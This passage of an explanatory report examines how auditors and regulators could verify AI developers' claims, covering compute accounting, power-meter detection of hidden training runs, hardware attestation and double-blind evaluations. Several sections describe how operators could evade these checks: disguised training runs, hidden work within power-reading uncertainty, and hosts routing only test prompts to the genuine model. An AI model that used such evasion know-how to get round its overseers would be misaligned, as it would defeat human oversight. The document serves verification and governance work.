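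An honest developer's declared hours may also not match its computing records. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that a developer describes as 10^25 operations might take 1.5 × 10^25, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If our developer had calculated its declared hours from the design of its models and ignored this repetition, 12 percent extra work would explain the whole gap. Job logs that record actual chip time avoid the problem.

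The length of the period also matters. If each quarter left 16 million hours unexplained, the total over a year would be enough for about 9 × 10^25 operations, almost a run of 10^26. An auditor should therefore carry unexplained hours forward from one quarter to the next.

### Thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26

According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations, or of expecting to reach it, and the total includes computing used for fine-tuning and for generating training data. A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic called the same figure a starting point for regulation when it supported California's frontier AI law, SB 53.

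In the example, a run of 10^26 operations would take 69 million chip-hours, or 46 percent of all the busy time. An auditor could rule out such a run with rough records. A run of 10^25 would take 7 million chip-hours, less than 5 percent, so the auditor would need records of every category of work to be accurate within a few percent. The EU's rules allow larger errors. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a developer can estimate its computing from chip use or from the model's design, and the estimate has to be accurate within 30 percent, so a developer that reported 0.8 × 10^25 might have used slightly more than 10^25.

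Lower thresholds matter more now because developers get more from the same amount of computing. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, which it expects would affect its own models more than most.

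In Europe, by contrast, critics think the 10^25 threshold is out of date. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass it and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and governments had urged it to do so.

No outsider can yet confirm McCandlish's statement. backslashN (2026) points out in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that the figure includes training after the main run, and worries that agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters would miss such models. A reply notes that "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's strongest models used more. Each company that rents chips to Anthropic could check only its own share.

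### Which records a landlord can supply

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company that owns them keeps its own records. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should log their activity so that inspectors could analyse it later. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that cloud companies should secure AI systems, keep records for governments, verify what customers do and act against those who break the rules. It also argues that cloud companies can tell how much computing a job used, and whether it was large-scale training, from information that they mostly already have and that doesn't reveal customers' data.

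Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, turned this idea into an audit procedure. For each large customer, the cloud company calculates:

Operations = peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × active seconds × number of chips

If the cloud company can't measure the share of peak, it uses a standard assumption or estimates the share from power use. It then adds up the customer's jobs, compares the total with the hours it billed, and reports twice a year to the US export control agency or to an approved auditor. As of July 2026, US export rules didn't directly regulate access to cloud computing, so they didn't require any cloud company to do this.

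If our developer rents all its chips from one cloud company, that company's records can confirm that there were 100,000 chips and, if it meters them, how busy they were. The cloud company may know little about what the chips were doing, so accounting for the 135 million hours still depends on the developer's logs. If the developer owns the chips, it supplies all three figures itself.

| Figure | Evidence if the developer rents | Evidence if the developer owns |
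|---|---|---|
| 216 million hours available | Landlord's contract and inventory | Developer's inventory, chip sellers' invoices |
| 151 million hours busy | Landlord's meters and allocation logs | Developer's meters, power company's bills as a rough check |
| 135 million hours explained | Developer's job logs, customers' payments | Developer's job logs, customers' payments |
| No chips elsewhere | Reports from other landlords | Chip sales, electricity use, buildings |

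A computing provider's bills are not enough by themselves to check claims about training. Anthropic pays SpaceX a fixed monthly price for capacity, so the bills would be the same whether the chips were training a model or standing idle. An auditor would need records of how the chips were used. Brundage and colleagues include how a company divides its computing among the non-public information that auditors should see, but an auditor who gets this information only from the developer still relies on the developer's account.

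### What outsiders can see of an owner's chips

An integrated developer can't hide everything about its computing. It usually has to buy chips, power them and house them in a large building, and each step leaves records outside the company.

Chip sellers know what they sold, but chips can pass through other companies before reaching a developer. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, sells some directly and others through server makers, distributors and resellers. Avellar and Grunewald note that US export filings record shipments over time, not the chips at a site today, and suggest that inspectors check a random sample of serial numbers. In 2026, prosecutors accused three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly used replica servers that didn't work, with serial-number stickers to satisfy inspectors. Inspectors should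 therefore confirm that the equipment runs. Google designs its own chips, so the firms that manufacture them hold the outside records of its purchases.

Electricity use provides another check. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) separates the task of finding all the chips that could train a model from that of confirming that their owner uses them as declared. It addresses the first task by accounting for the power that flows through a national grid. It excludes power that a site generates for itself, so a data centre with its own gas turbines would need a separate check. Building permits and satellite images can show where a large site is being built. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

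These sources mostly show capacity, which sets an upper limit on what a developer could have trained. An outsider who knew only that our developer had 100,000 chips would calculate a limit of 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, and so could not rule out a training run of 10^26 operations. For a firm with 2,000 of the same chips, the limit would be 0.6 × 10^25. If that firm rented no other computing, outsiders could confirm without its logs that it had trained nothing above 10^25 operations in those 90 days. This check would not work for SpaceX's Memphis data centres, which are far too large.

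### What a power meter can reveal

A meter on a data centre's supply cable is useful because the operator's software can't change its readings. But the energy that a chip needs for one operation varies with the type of arithmetic and the numbers involved, so the same reading can mean different amounts of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a meter reading leaves possible. Leaving aside the limit set by the time available on the chips, it is at most:

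(declared operations × range of energy per declared operation + range of idle energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Researchers found that on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, a declared operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, while a hidden one could use as little as 0.51. The 1.09-picojoule uncertainty about each declared operation could therefore conceal about two hidden ones, as long as the chip had time to run them. In the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the machine could have done using the declared type of arithmetic. The figure can exceed 1 because chips do some types of arithmetic faster than others. The researchers also constructed a case that hid work equal to at least 0.41 times that maximum.

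The fraction falls to 0.059 if the auditor can re-run the declared work under the same conditions and the operator accepts further restrictions. For our developer's limit of 3.1 × 10^26 operations, that would leave room for about 1.8 × 10^25. Even this unusually strict inspection would therefore settle a claim about 10^26 operations but not one about 10^25. The calculation assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work took place, and the measurements come from individual chips, not a whole data centre.

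A meter may be better at showing what kind of work is going on. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, which makes their power use rise and fall in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a method that follows this rhythm as it drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It still detected at least 87 percent of runs within a day when the operator used the most effective disguise tested.

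In small experiments, an operator using that disguise needed 93 to 267 percent more computing to train a model equally well. In our example, the unexplained 2.3 × 10^25 operations would then be equivalent to an ordinary run of 0.6 to 1.2 × 10^25. However, the power data came from a model of a data centre, and other machines with a similar rhythm also set off the detector.

Sensors on individual chips are more precise. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports 97 percent accuracy in distinguishing training from other work, using five-second recordings of one chip's power. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that records a chip's normal work and then looks for departures from it. The monitor detected all 188 episodes in which training was mixed with permitted work, with a median delay of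 three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that frequency held, 100,000 monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so an auditor would probably have to monitor a sample. The auditor should also supervise the reference recording, because if the operator secretly trained a model during it, the monitor could miss later training.

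Chips also measure their own power use and temperature, and these readings can be collected with no added overhead. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used such readings from 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, this approach was 98.2 percent accurate overall but only 43 to 87 percent accurate on the hardest disguised jobs. Whoever controls the machines could also falsify the readings, so they are better evidence if a landlord collects them than if the developer does.

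Renting also makes the sensors easier to install. A landlord can put a meter on its own cables and give an auditor the readings if its contract with the developer allows this. If the developer owns the building, it has to agree to the meter, unless a regulator can require one.

### Proving what went into a declared run

Accounting for chips doesn't reveal what data a developer trained on. A hospital might want proof that a developer kept its patients' records out of training, and a customer comparing models might want proof that a developer didn't train on the test questions.

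Cryptographers can prove that a calculation took place as stated without revealing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that a proof of training certifies every update to a model's weights, using data and starting weights that the developer committed to in advance. Fine-tuning is the natural place to start because it can leave the large original model fixed and change only a small add-on. The main obstacle for full training runs has been the amount of computation required. One earlier system needed just under a second to prove each update for a model with 10 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

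Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, reduced the computation needed by checking only some updates. Their software records a fingerprint of the weights and the data at each update, and links the records so that nobody can alter one without breaking the chain. It then repeats a random sample of updates, about 1 percent, and checks that the results match. In a simplified calculation, if a developer slipped in k false updates, the chance of repeating at least one would be 1 − 0.99^k, which is 39 percent for 50 false updates and 95 percent for 300.

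In tests, the method detected added, removed or substituted data with near certainty in amounts that earlier research had found could corrupt a model. An older statistical method needed little computation but could not reliably detect added data. For a model with 2 billion weights, the checks took at most 19 percent more time and 11 percent more memory. With the same overhead, a frontier run that took 60 million of our developer's chip-hours would need up to about 11 million more for the checks.

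Liu and Sharma tested models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights, far smaller than the leading ones, so the overhead for a frontier model is unknown. The method also assumes that the developer can't tamper with a checking program that runs on the developer's own machines. Hardware attestation might make this assumption more reasonable.

An integrated developer can produce such a proof as easily as one that rents, but the proof covers only the run it describes, so a developer could supply one for one model without disclosing another. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests combining the two approaches. Each job would produce a receipt, and the receipts together would show that no job belonged to a forbidden run and that the total matched the data centre's capacity. Auditors could check the claim without seeing the developer's code or data. The chips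 or devices that would issue reliable receipts still need development, and Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get around both built-in and external monitoring until there is substantial progress.

### Weaknesses in the landlord's evidence

An auditor should allow for collusion or reluctance to cooperate when a cloud provider has a stake in the developer renting its chips, as Amazon has in Anthropic. But Amazon also uses its figures in its financial accounts, and changing a developer's chip-hours might mean changing a bill that an accountant will see. This protection is weaker if the developer pays a fixed price. The auditor could compare the provider's figures with electricity bills for the same site, since the power company probably has no stake in the developer.

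Confidentiality is a problem even when the cloud provider is honest. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes objections that checking cloud customers' identities would conflict with privacy rules, and doubts that monitoring their activity on a large scale would be legally and commercially viable. A count of chip-hours reveals much less, but most AI companies still treat their total as a trade secret. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's figures had a competitive downside. Google already knows how many of its chips Anthropic rents, but Anthropic would have good reason to object if Google also saw how many it rents from Amazon. Cloud providers could send their figures to a regulator or a shared auditor instead of to each other.

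Somebody needs to add the clouds' figures together. If a developer ran 0.6 × 10^25 training operations at each of four clouds, none of them would see more than 10^25, although the total would be 2.4 × 10^25. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies this as the main limitation of cloud records, which stop at each provider and leave out computing that a developer owns. Avellar and Grunewald propose an information-sharing system like the one banks use to detect fraud. If every cloud had to report its large customers, the reports could also reveal a provider that the developer had left off its list. An integrated developer already has the total in its own records, but if that total is wrong, there may be no second firm to contradict it.

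Small training runs are hardest to find under either arrangement. Developers now improve a model after its main training run with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. This stage might use 10^24 operations, or 0.7 million of our developer's 151 million busy chip-hours. An error of even 1 percent in the accounts would hide it. Part of this training consists of generating answers, which could look like serving customers in power-meter readings.

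Another proposed measure has the same limitation. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published how well their models predict text after the main training run, so that companies could agree not to pass certain levels until their safety work has caught up. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

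For these smaller runs, the best evidence may come from job logs and employees. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes and staff interviews partly because they need no new technology. But a small team could run a short post-training job, so fewer people would be able to report it.

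## Proving what software is running with hardware attestation

Many of the checks described so far fail if a developer secretly changes the software on its own machines. Liu and Sharma's record of a training run, for example, is only as reliable as the program that keeps it. Hardware attestation lets outsiders confirm which software a machine is running, because a chip inside the machine signs a statement identifying the software, and the operator can't forge that statement. Outsiders have to trust the chip's maker, which may be the developer itself if the developer is vertically integrated.

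### From start-up to the first request

Suppose our insurer wants to send medical claims to a host, but only if the host's machine deletes each claim after answering and runs a particular misuse filter.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that hardware attestation starts at the chip factory. The manufacturer burns a secret number into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a private signing key that the host can't read. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

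When the machine starts, each layer of software measures the next one before running it. The measurement is a hash, a number calculated from every byte of a file. The machine also creates a new pair of encryption keys. The chip then signs a report containing the measurements and the new public key.

The insurer's program sends the machine a random number, which the signed report must include, so the host can't reuse an old report. The program checks the signature and looks for the measurement on a public list of approved software. If it finds a match, it encrypts the claim with the machine's public key and sends it.

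A toy version of the calculation shows what happens if someone at the host weakens the filter. It assigns each file a number. At each step, it multiplies the running total by 31, adds the next file's number, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 9,973. Weakening the filter changes its file's number from 560 to 561.

| Layer, in starting order | File's number | Running total, approved filter | Running total, weakened filter |
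|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| Operating system | 845 | 4,317 | 4,317 |
| Misuse filter | 560 or 561 | 4,738 | 4,739 |
| Program that runs the model | 307 | 7,563 | 7,594 |

The public list contains 7,563 but not 7,594, so the insurer's program sends nothing to a machine that reports 7,594. The toy formula is easy to cheat, since changing the last file's number from 307 to 276 would bring the total back to 7,563. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 are designed to make such adjustments infeasible.

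If the host controls the list, it might also add 7,594 to it. The insurer's program would then accept the weakened filter, but the host would have left a public record of the change. That record is useful only if outsiders can find out what the listed software does. Trask and colleagues recommend software that anyone can rebuild from public source code with exactly the same measurement. One honest person who rebuilds it and gets a different number can then expose a substitution. The lowest layers, such as the firmware inside an Intel or AMD processor, are usually secret, so customers have to trust the chip maker about them.

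### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests too complex for an iPhone or Mac. Apple designed the server chips, the operating system, the service and the devices that send the requests, so it could make every layer support attestation without needing a supplier's agreement.

According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the servers have no remote login for engineers and no general-purpose logging. They delete each request after answering it, and a restart destroys the keys to anything left on the disk. They run only code that Apple has signed, and the model files have the same protection against tampering. Without that protection, an attacker could replace the model without changing the code. The security firm Trail of Bits assessed Apple's design in *PCC* (2024) and mentioned that it had built an attack that swaps a model's weights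 as software loads them.

Apple records the measurement of every production version in a public log, which it designed so that nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. Apple devices encrypt requests only for servers whose measurements appear in the log. Apple promised to publish the software itself within 90 days of the log entry or when relevant updates became available, whichever came first. A version could therefore handle requests for weeks before outsiders could examine it, but Apple could not later deny having approved it.

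Apple gives researchers the compiled programs, tools for running them on a Mac and rewards for finding serious flaws. It publishes only part of the source code, and compiled programs are much harder to understand without their source code. Trail of Bits reported that the cryptographer Matthew Green thought it was unclear how much of the machine-learning software Apple would release.

Apple also tries to stop anyone from singling out a user. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address, and each request carries a single-use credential that doesn't identify the sender. This makes tests by outsiders more convincing, because Apple would struggle to send researchers to clean servers and other users to altered ones.

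The user still has to trust Apple's chips, since Apple issues the certificates that vouch for them. To guard against tampering, Apple takes detailed images of each server's components before sealing it, and several teams check the server again at the data centre. An observer unaffiliated with Apple monitors the process. Apple also commissioned a SOC 3 report, a short auditor's report that companies can publish, on the controls over the system that prepares the servers. These checks would make it harder for an outsider or a single employee to insert a doctored chip. They give less assurance against tampering by Apple itself, which designs the chip and hired the auditor.

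### When Private Cloud Compute moved into Google's data centres

Google and Apple announced jointly in January that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Gemini, and that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute (Google, 2026). In June, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud, so that second claim remained true even though some requests now went to Google's data centres. The Next Web (2026) reported that the rebuilt Siri uses a model with 1.2 trillion parameters (weights) on Nvidia processors in those data centres. Simple requests stay on the device, and moderately difficult ones go to Apple's own servers.

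The Google machines in Apple's Private Cloud Compute combine Nvidia's AI processors, Intel's general-purpose processors and Google's Titan security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps control of the software, and its devices accept only versions it has approved. Apple also keeps a permanent record of all the Google hardware in the service. For any component that could leak users' data, attestation must rest on signing keys from at least two independent vendors. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Apple and Google built open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders could inspect it.

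The extra vendors make a false attestation less likely but add places where data could leak. Suppose two vendors fail independently, and each has a 1 percent chance of having its signing key stolen or misused. If a forger needs both keys, the chance of a false attestation is 0.01 percent. But if each vendor's chip also has a 1 percent chance of a flaw that exposes data, and both chips handle the same request, the chance of a leak is about 2 percent.

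Apple alone can no longer vouch for these machines, which makes the attestation harder for a dishonest Apple to fake. However, Google now has physical access to machines that process Apple users' requests. Apple planned to introduce the full protections gradually over the summer of 2026, so early users of the Google-hosted service had less protection than the final design promised. Apple also promised an updated security guide and details of the research programme later in the year.

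### Google's Private AI Compute

Google built a similar service for phones, which its *Private AI Compute* describes as "one integrated Google tech stack". The most useful outside account is *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* by Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), a review by the security firm NCC Group. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it and reported several flaws, the most notable of which they considered low risk or hard to exploit.

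The main difference from Apple's system is that an Apple device checks the server's measurement before it sends a request, while a phone using Google's service relies on Google to do the check. The phone encrypts its request with a Google public key built into its software. Google's key store decrypts the request only for a server that has a token from Borg Prime, the system that manages all tasks on Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation.

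Anderson and colleagues concluded that this protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google as a whole could expose users' data by having Borg Prime approve an altered server. They considered this power unavoidable because Google designs the processors that handle the data. Google's power over the processors is unavoidable, but Apple's design shows that a phone can check the measurement itself. If Google's phones did so, Google would have to put the altered software on a public list or tamper with the hardware, and either would be harder to hide than a false token.

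Google publishes hashes of its server programs before they handle requests. A hash can confirm that a program hasn't changed, but it doesn't show what the program does. At the time of a 2025 review, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence and more of the code. The review excluded the phone apps and the underlying AMD-based security platform. It described a system that kept users' data only in temporary memory, so an auditor could not rely on it for the new persistent storage layer announced in Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026).

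Google also uses an outside chip maker for part of its attestation. Its first AI processor system with this kind of protection, announced in 2026, relies on AMD host processors even though Google makes its own, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*.

### Renting attested processors

Our insurer might instead use a host that rents Nvidia processors from a cloud company. Intel or AMD would sign the report about the machine's main processor, and Nvidia would sign one about the AI processor. For example, the experimental system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) checks the first report with Intel's tools and the second with an Nvidia online service. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to deceive the customer. Nvidia sells to much of the AI industry, so it would risk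 a great deal by forging a report for one host.

This separation disappears if the cloud company also makes the security chip. Amazon makes the chip for its Nitro Enclaves, the protected areas of its machines. An auditor who used them to check Anthropic's claims would therefore have to trust a company that owns part of Anthropic.

| Arrangement | Who signs for the machine | Who checks the measurement | Who could fake the result |
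|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's own servers | Apple | The user's Apple device | Apple |
| Apple's service on Google Cloud | At least two independent vendors | The user's Apple device | The vendors together, or Apple through the device's software |
| Google's Private AI Compute | AMD for the host processors, Google for its AI processors | Google | Google |
| Nvidia processors rented from a cloud | Intel or AMD, and Nvidia | The customer, or a service the customer trusts | A chip maker and the cloud company together |

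Attestation can protect customers' data from the developer as well as the cloud provider. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes a service in which neither Cohere, the developer, nor the cloud provider can see customers' data. Cohere plans to publish all the software that runs the service so that auditors can confirm that it doesn't keep or leak data. Until then, customers can check that the software hasn't changed but must rely on Cohere's account of what it does.

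If the insurer uses a host for Moonshot's Kimi, it can also confirm that the host is running the genuine model, provided the attested software measures the weights as it loads them. Kimi's weights are published, so anyone can calculate their hash and compare it with the measurement. For a closed model, only someone with access to the weights could calculate the hash independently.

### Flaws, physical attacks and cost

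An attestation covers only what the machine measures. Before Meta launched an AI feature for WhatsApp on AMD and Nvidia hardware, Trail of Bits examined its design and found 28 problems, eight of them severe. For example, the machine loaded some settings after it had measured its software, so an insider could have used those settings to run code that copied messages, and the attestation would still have passed. Another flaw would have let an attacker who had broken into one machine keep reusing its old attestation report.

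Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) says Meta fixed 16 of the 28 problems fully and four partly. Meta explained why it left the other eight, which were minor or informational, unfixed. Several of the serious flaws arose where Meta's software relied on information from AMD's hardware. A company that designs both, as Apple does, may find it easier to avoid such mistakes, but nobody can tell how much easier without a comparable audit of Apple's system.

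Researchers have also demonstrated physical attacks on protected systems from both Intel and AMD. These attacks need access to the machine, which a host always has, so a skilled host might defeat the protection without the chip maker's help. Meta responded by restricting which processors its system would trust. Apple's hardware records and component images serve a similar purpose.

Estimates of the overhead vary with the hardware. Trask and colleagues cite a figure from Nvidia's own engineers of less than 5 percent for the company's H100 processor. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) instead used Amazon's protected machines, which had no AI processors. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 there, compared with $2.61 on an ordinary machine with the same number of processor cores and $0.12 on an unprotected Nvidia processor. The protection therefore roughly doubled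 the cost, and most of the remaining gap came from the lack of an AI processor.

### What a matching measurement leaves open

The insurer's check will still pass if the approved misuse filter misses half of all harmful requests. A tester needs a copy of the filter or access to the machine to find out how many it misses.

Attestation also can't rule out undisclosed training on machines the developer leaves out, so an auditor would still need the chip counts and power records described earlier.

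Promises to protect privacy and to detect misuse can also conflict. A server like Apple's, which deletes every request, gives users strong evidence of privacy but leaves no text to search for misuse later. Anthropic's 30-day storage rule would need attested software that instead keeps the text and limits who can read it. Attestation could support either promise, but the developer has to choose between them.

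### Testing a closed model without seeing it

If outside evaluators test a closed model through the developer's API, the developer can see their questions and might, deliberately or not, train later models on them. If they ask for the weights instead, the developer will usually refuse. With attestation, the two sides can put the questions and the weights into one protected machine without revealing them to each other.

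Trask and colleagues tried this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single Nvidia H100 processor in Google's cloud. The evaluators came from Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, an AI auditing research institute. AVERI used questions that no model had processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm.

In the basic procedure, one side starts the protected machine and both check its measurement. They then upload the model, the questions and their code, and the machine runs the test only after each side has approved the other's code. Either side can hide parts of its code if software confirms that the hidden parts use only an agreed list of functions that can't send data out. The machine releases the results to the agreed recipients and then shuts down.

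This was a large step beyond a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, that trial used only public material. It tested an old model, GPT-2, with five questions.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, state that Google could not see the questions, but this claim requires more trust in Google than the full method would. Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. Some of its code for running the model was too difficult to replace with open-source parts, so the evaluators could not inspect everything. Outsiders also could not rebuild the machine's operating system and get an identical copy. Trask and colleagues acknowledge all three weaknesses, and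 AVERI knowingly accepted the uninspected code. Running the test in another company's cloud, with an independent service to verify the report, would remove much of the reliance on Google.

The pilot protected the evaluators' questions, but it didn't show customers that the model they use is the one that AVERI tested.

### Connecting a test result to each answer

Schnabl and colleagues designed a procedure that provides this connection:

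1. The developer and the auditor load the encrypted model, test questions and test program into a protected machine.
2. The machine runs the test and signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model, questions and program. The statement goes into a public log.
3. When a customer later sends a request, a protected machine checks that its model has the same hash. It returns the answer with a signed statement linking the model, the request, the answer and the test result.

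If the insurer received a harmful answer, it could show a regulator exactly which model had produced it and which test that model had passed. If a vendor fine-tuned the model, the model's hash would change, so customers could see that the old test result no longer applied.

The procedure also lets a developer test a smaller, quantised copy and apply the result to the full model, with a signed statement that the copy was made from that model. This needs care because the two can behave differently. In the researchers' experiment with a small Llama model, the quantised copy answered 51.4 percent of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 percent for the fuller version.

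Customers still have to trust the company that made the protected machine. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware so that each customer can choose whose signature to trust. But every additional machine needs a copy of the model and the questions, and a flaw in any machine could leak both.

A dishonest host can pass behavioural tests of a hosted model by sending only the test prompts to the genuine model. Requiring a signature on every answer would prevent this, because the host would have to run the genuine model every time. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype of this technique, which it calls provable inference, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on research into verifying AI. Developers also have a reason to want it, since it could reveal that an employee or intruder had tampered with a model in use.

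These methods do not yet reach the highest AI Assurance Level, at which auditors could rule out serious deception. Brundage and colleagues consider that level not yet feasible. Cryptographic proofs that a stated model produced an answer would remove the need to trust a chip maker, so they would be most useful for checking a developer that designs its own chips. However, Schnabl and colleagues describe these proofs as orders of magnitude slower than protected hardware.

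## Auditing a whole AI company

Attested hardware can show that an answer came from a tested model. Our insurer may also want to know whether the developer keeps its promises about everything it trains, guards and sells. The insurer would probably start with what the developer has published.

### What outsiders can check from published documents

*From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) scored 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers on a six-part form to see whether a reader could confirm each claim using only the information released with it. About 13 claims (21 percent) passed. The usual problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of tests, and a lack of access to what a reader would need to repeat them.

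To check a developer's claim that its model refuses 98 percent of harmful requests, an insurer would need the requests, the model's exact version and settings, and a definition of refusal. A more careful developer could supply the definition and the settings, but many keep the requests secret so that nobody can train a model to pass the test.

The 21 percent figure is rough because the sample was small and Chaudhury designed the scoring. A claim that failed may still be true, and an auditor with access to the company's records might be able to confirm it.

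In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed giving outside auditors more access than ordinary users have. The auditors would check developers' claims and compare their practices with the law, industry standards and the companies' own policies. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. They usually worked under confidential contracts and tested a model once, even though the developer might change it soon afterwards.

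Several of the proposal's authors work for AVERI, the auditing institute that took part in Google's double-blind test, and three work for METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI models. Both organisations would gain influence if audits became common. But the authors also discuss the failures at Enron and Wirecard of auditors who depended on a few large clients for most of their income.

### Why a clean test of one part can mislead

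Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds of abstraction error, the mistake of judging the whole from a test of one part. One is assuming that safe parts make a safe system, as in the earlier example of the hospital's two agents. They call the others portfolio blindness, configuration drift and boundary mismatch.

Portfolio blindness means auditing the most visible system and missing a riskier one. Besides its main product, a developer may have preview versions for partners, models fine-tuned for single customers, and internal tools with wider permissions. It may also have sent a copy of the weights to a customer's own data centre. An auditor can check a modular developer's lists of models and weight copies against its cloud providers' records, but has no such check on an integrated developer's lists.

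Configuration drift happens when a model's weights stay the same but the system around them changes. If an auditor tests a model in March and the developer lets it send emails in April, the March result may no longer apply. Each additional sales channel has settings that can drift separately. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change. An auditor might review a company's management once or twice a year, examine each major release or incident when it happens, and monitor settings continuously with automated tools.

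Boundary mismatch means checking security in the wrong place. A company may protect its public API well but leave its training machines or research files exposed. Thieves have stolen AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to examine models and systems, computing hardware, and governance together. For example, a company that cannot account for how its computing hardware is used may be hiding something, or may not know what its staff are doing.

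### How many firms each level of audit needs

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ in how much auditors see and how much they take on trust. The number of firms that must cooperate with the audit also depends on how the developer is organised. An integrated developer might own its data centres, sell only through its own service and buy chips from one outside maker, whereas Anthropic rents machines from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX and resells through the first three.

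An **AAL-1** audit gives limited assurance. The auditor tests several versions of one system through an API, can switch off its safety filters, and sees the model's written reasoning. The company also supplies some internal documents and written statements, which the auditor largely accepts. The audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but not undisclosed systems or training runs, or gaps between the company's documents and its practice. Integration makes almost no difference because only the developer has to cooperate.

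At AAL-2, which gives moderate assurance, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, such as samples of training logs, records of how the company divided its computing, and interviews with staff. The auditor also repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one on sale. The auditor can still miss long-running concealment and problems outside the samples. An auditor of Anthropic could use an ordinary account to compare the model on Bedrock with the audited one. But only AWS could show whether its misuse monitoring works, so the auditor might need help from three resellers.

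At **AAL-3 (high assurance)**, the audit covers every activity by default, and the lead auditor stays for several years with access to the weights, training data and detailed computing records. The auditor could then conclude that the company had hidden no training run above an agreed size, assuming that the monitoring equipment works and nobody has tampered with the hardware supply chain. Anthropic's auditor would need computing records from all four companies that rent it computing capacity, while an integrated developer could supply all the records itself.

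At **AAL-4, very high assurance**, several teams work continuously, make unannounced visits and use attestation. They destroy sample chips to look for tampering and offer rewards to people who report hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China. A completely new method of evasion could still succeed. The auditors would probably need the chip makers' help too. For Anthropic, that would add at least Nvidia, since Google and Amazon already count as landlords.

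| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Estimated readiness | Firms needed, integrated | Firms needed, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Now | 1 | 1 |
| AAL-2 | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 | 1 | 5 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 | 2 | At least 6 |

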